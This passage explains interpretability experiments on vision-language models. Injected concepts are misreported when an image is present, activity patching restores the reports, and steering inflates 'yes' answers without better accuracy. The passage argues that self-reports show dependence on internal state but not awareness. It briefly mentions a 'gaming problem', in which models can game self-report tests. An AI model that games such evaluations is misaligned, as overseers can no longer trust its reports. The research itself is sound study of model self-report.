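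*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested models that process both images and text, and found that a picture could stop a model from correctly reporting an injected concept. The researchers replaced the internal activity from the picture with activity from a plain grey image. Correct reports returned when they did this in the network's early layers. When they did it in later layers, the model's answers often described the injected concept as visible in the picture, so the concept was still affecting the answers but was attributed to the wrong source.

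The researchers also used half of the concepts to find a direction in the model's internal activity associated with reporting an injection, then strengthened that direction while testing the other half. This restored correct reports with one set of instructions, but with another the model said "yes" more often without getting better at naming the concept. More frequent reports are not necessarily more accurate, so a researcher has to check what each one says.

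These experiments avoid part of the gaming problem because the researcher knows what changed inside the model. They provide good evidence that some reports depend on the model's internal state, since the reports change when the state does. They are much weaker evidence of awareness, because a system can monitor and accurately report its own state without being aware of anything, as a smoke alarm does when it chirps because its battery is low.
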